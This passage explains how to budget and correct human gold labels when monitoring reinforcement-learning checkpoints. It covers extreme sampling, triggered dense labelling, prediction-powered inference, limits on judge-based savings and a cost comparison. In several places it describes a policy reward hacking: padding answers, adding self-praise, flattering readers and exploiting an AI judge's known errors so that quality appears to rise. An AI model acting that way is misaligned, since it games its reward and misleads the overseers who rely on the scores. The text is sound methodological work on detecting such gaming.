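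Labeling responses from the extremes widens the feature's spread, which raises the correlation even though the slope stays the same, the reverse of range restriction. Doubling the spread raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.53, so the evaluator should report slopes. Labels at the extremes also give no information about the middle. If quality peaks at 300 words and people rate only answers of about 200 and 400 words, the slope is zero and the ratings don't show that the best answers lie in between. Some labels should therefore go to responses of ordinary length.

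Selecting extreme responses saves fewer labels with three features, because the longest responses don't necessarily contain the most self-praise. The evaluator has to select extremes for each feature separately or accept a smaller gain on each. The evaluator also can't estimate the mean gold score from the selected responses without reweighting them, since very long answers may be unusually bad.

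### Labelling densely after a cheap signal

Feature levels cost almost nothing to track, so an evaluator can label a few responses at most checkpoints and many only when a feature starts to grow. If T is the number of checkpoints, D of which get dense labelling,

total labels = (T − D) × sparse + D × dense.

Labelling 50 responses at each of eight checkpoints and 362 at each of the other four, including the baseline, takes 1,848 labels, or 43% of the 4,344 needed for dense labelling throughout. Saving checkpoints makes this safer because, if length jumps at step 350, the evaluator can go back and label responses from step 300. As long as the trigger depends only on the feature and not on the gold scores, it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate of the later test.

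But as in the earlier examples, the slope can fall to zero or the policy can learn to flatter its readers while all three feature levels stay the same. Collecting a few gold labels at every checkpoint partly guards against this, because they can reveal a large fall in the mean gold score whatever its cause.

Akter and colleagues used much less human checking. A trigger flagged 4.2% of checkpoints for human spot checks, which took about 25 minutes per ten-checkpoint run. At three minutes per response, that allows eight ratings, which may be enough to check a few doubtful rewrites. But estimating a change in the judge–human correlation as large as theirs would take 63 labels at each of two checkpoints.

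Some prompts may also be more informative than others. Lee examined whether evaluators could save labels by first screening prompt types, then concentrating on those with the clearest human preferences. This helps only if a few types account for most of the signal. In Chatbot Arena and in MT-Bench, a curated set of test questions, the signal was mostly spread across many types, and in that case no allocation does substantially better than labelling in proportion to how common each type is. Curating the prompts helped more, because variation between prompts was 1.5 times lower in MT-Bench than in Chatbot Arena, which made differences between models easier to detect. A curated set is a reasonable choice for comparing checkpoints, though it may leave out the prompts on which the policy has learned to exploit its reward.

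### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small human sample to estimate an AI judge's average error and subtract it:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all other responses + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled responses.

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 responses from one checkpoint an average score of 7.2. People rate another 100 responses chosen at random and give them an average of 6.5, while the judge gives the same 100 an average of 7.3. The judge's scores are 0.8 points too high on average, and subtracting this from 7.2 gives a corrected mean of 6.4, whatever the cause of the error.

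The human labels determine the bias correction, and the judge's scores reduce the noise. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its scores track human ratings poorly. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of responses with human labels, N is the total number of responses and ρ is the correlation between the judge and the human raters. With n = 100, N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.84, 100 labels are worth 274. If the correlation falls to 0.61, as it did for Akter and colleagues' GPT-4 judge, they are worth only 150. The saving therefore shrinks when a policy starts exploiting the judge, which is when the evaluator most needs precision.

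Arawjo's simulations suggest that the method is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4, where it increases the effective number of labels by about half. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. In a monitored run, each checkpoint is a condition, because the judge's bias can change as the policy changes. A correction estimated at the first checkpoint would miss errors that training introduces later.

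The correction is still needed when the judge and raters agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, tests on uncorrected judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. When a judge's scores have little random error, even a small bias toward one condition looks statistically significant.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations resembles a comparison of two checkpoints. In synthetic data, a new prompt makes a model's feedback better by 1.5 points but shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge's agreement with human raters is 0.83. The difference in raw judge scores is −0.08 points (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98). After correction with 15 human labels per condition, it is 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). In a training run, the same bias would make a policy that has learned to pad its answers appear to improve.

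PPI also works for regression slopes. The evaluator estimates the slope of the judge's score on a feature from all responses, then adds the slope of the human rating minus the judge's score, estimated from the labelled responses. If the judge's score rises by 0.70 points per heading and the difference falls by 0.65, the corrected feature–gold slope is 0.05. Even the training reward could replace the judge's score, since the correction doesn't require unbiased scores. The gain in precision depends on how well the scores predict the human ratings after allowing for the prompt, and they may do so much less well than their overall correlation suggests.

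The labelled responses must be a random sample, or at least one drawn with known probabilities that the analysis accounts for. This conflicts with labelling only the extremes of a feature, so the simplest approach is to keep a random sample for the means and a separate sample for the slopes. Arawjo also warns against using the labelled responses to improve the judge's prompt, since the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

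*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes collecting more human labels for the kinds of response on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. Suppose the human–judge difference has a standard deviation of 1 point on short answers and 2 points on long ones, and each kind makes up half of the responses. Labeling 30 short answers and 60 long ones gives a variance 10% lower than labeling 45 of each. The reduction is small, but this split also puts more labels on long answers, where exploitation is more likely.

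An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen method, estimates how often the judge accepts good responses and how often it rejects bad ones, and then solves for the true share of good responses. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its variance is higher than PPI's in large samples. For example, suppose that 60% of responses are good and that the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the bad ones. With 100 human labels and 1,000 further judge labels, their formulas give these standard errors:

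| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.4 |
| PPI | 4.0 |
| PPI++ | 3.6 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in its estimate. For any such method, rates measured on early responses may no longer hold once the policy has learned which errors the judge makes.

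### The twofold limit

As the judge scores more responses and N grows, the effective number of labels approaches a limit of n/(1 − ρ²). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit for pass–fail scores if it treats the judge as a black box and samples at random. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, in which case the effective number of labels is at most 2n.

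For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge scores 90 of the 100 correctly. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones, only half of its rejections are real failures, even though its agreement rate is 90%. In this case ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If both the model and the judge improve in the same way, ρ² gets closer to 0.5 but never exceeds it.

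A judge with a high agreement rate can even be useless. A judge that accepts every answer from this model also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, some judges save no labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, the saving in gold labels stayed below twofold except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give its confidence as a probability helped a little. With that change, the saving slightly exceeded twofold when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, but not when it judged stronger models. The earlier applications of PPI that Dorner and colleagues review rarely gained more than 50%.

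The limit is looser if the judge is better at judging than the policy is at answering. This may be true of many monitored runs, since a frontier model can judge an 8-billion-parameter policy, and checking an answer may be easier than writing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could in principle reduce the number of gold labels needed by up to a factor of four. The theorem also concerns mean scores, not feature–gold slopes. Still, a plan that relies on saving more than half of its human labels should first show in a pilot that it can.

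### A low-cost and a high-cost plan

The low-cost version of the hypothetical run tracks the mean gold score throughout and tests the features only after a warning. At each of the 12 checkpoints, an AI judge scores one response to each of 1,000 prompts, and people rate a random 30 of those responses. If length, headings or self-praise grows sharply, people rate four responses to each of 74 prompts at both the flagged checkpoint and the first one. That adds 592 ratings to the original 360.

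In the high-cost version, people rate four responses to each of 531 prompts at the first checkpoint and to each of 161 prompts at every later checkpoint. These prompt counts account for the Bonferroni correction for 33 tests and the larger baseline.

| | Low-cost version | High-cost version |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 952 | 9,208 |
| Hours of rating | 48 | 460 |
| Cost of human ratings | $1,428 | $13,812 |
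| Cost of AI-judge scores | $480 | $0 |
| Total cost | $1,908 | $13,812 |
| Smallest detectable fall in feature–gold correlation | 0.30 to 0, at the flagged checkpoint | 0.30 to 0.10, at any checkpoint |
| Smallest detectable fall in mean gold | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

The human costs assume three minutes per rating and $30 per hour, which are illustrative figures, not market prices. The price of 4 cents per AI judgment comes from *JudgeLM* (2023), which spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a frontier model reached perfect recall in a ranking experiment for about $0.42, but warns that such figures depend on prompt length, hidden reasoning and price changes. At either price, human ratings account for most of the cost.

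The detectable falls are calculated for 80% power. The calculations for mean gold assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the ratings and allow for 11 comparisons with the first checkpoint. The low-cost figure also assumes a judge with ρ² = 0.5. The high-cost figure assumes that half of the variance lies between prompts and that prompt averages correlate at 0.8 between checkpoints. If each checkpoint used new prompts, the smallest detectable fall in the high-cost version would be 0.4 points instead of 0.3.

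The correlations are with people's raw ratings. If those ratings have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 with true quality, so the low-cost version would miss the loss of many weaker relations. It is also limited in detecting changes in the mean gold rating, because the one-point fall it can detect is large on a scale where most ratings lie within 1.5 points of the average. Between warnings, this version can detect a collapse but not a gradual decline.

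Detecting a 60% win rate in a matched-pair comparison between the first and the flagged checkpoint would take another 194 decisive judgments, or about ten hours and $291. The comparison is worth adding to the low-cost version because the feature–gold slope can miss a loss of quality that is the same at every length.

Using specialist raters would change the budget far more than any statistical choice. If a doctor or lawyer takes ten minutes per response and charges $150 per hour, each rating costs $25. The ratings then cost $23,800 in the low-cost version and $230,200 in the high-cost one. Even if an AI judge halved the high-cost total, it would still be about $115,000.

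Bajaj (2026) claims in *Evaluation Blindness* that gold-standard human preference evaluation "is not run inline with training". Bajaj is an independent researcher making a general statement, so this is weak evidence about what developers do internally. If it is true, the time needed to collect gold labels may matter as much as their price. The 30 routine ratings take one person an hour and a half, but the 592 follow-up ratings take ten people about three hours. During that time, the developer must either pause the run or let it continue on a reward that may no longer measure quality.
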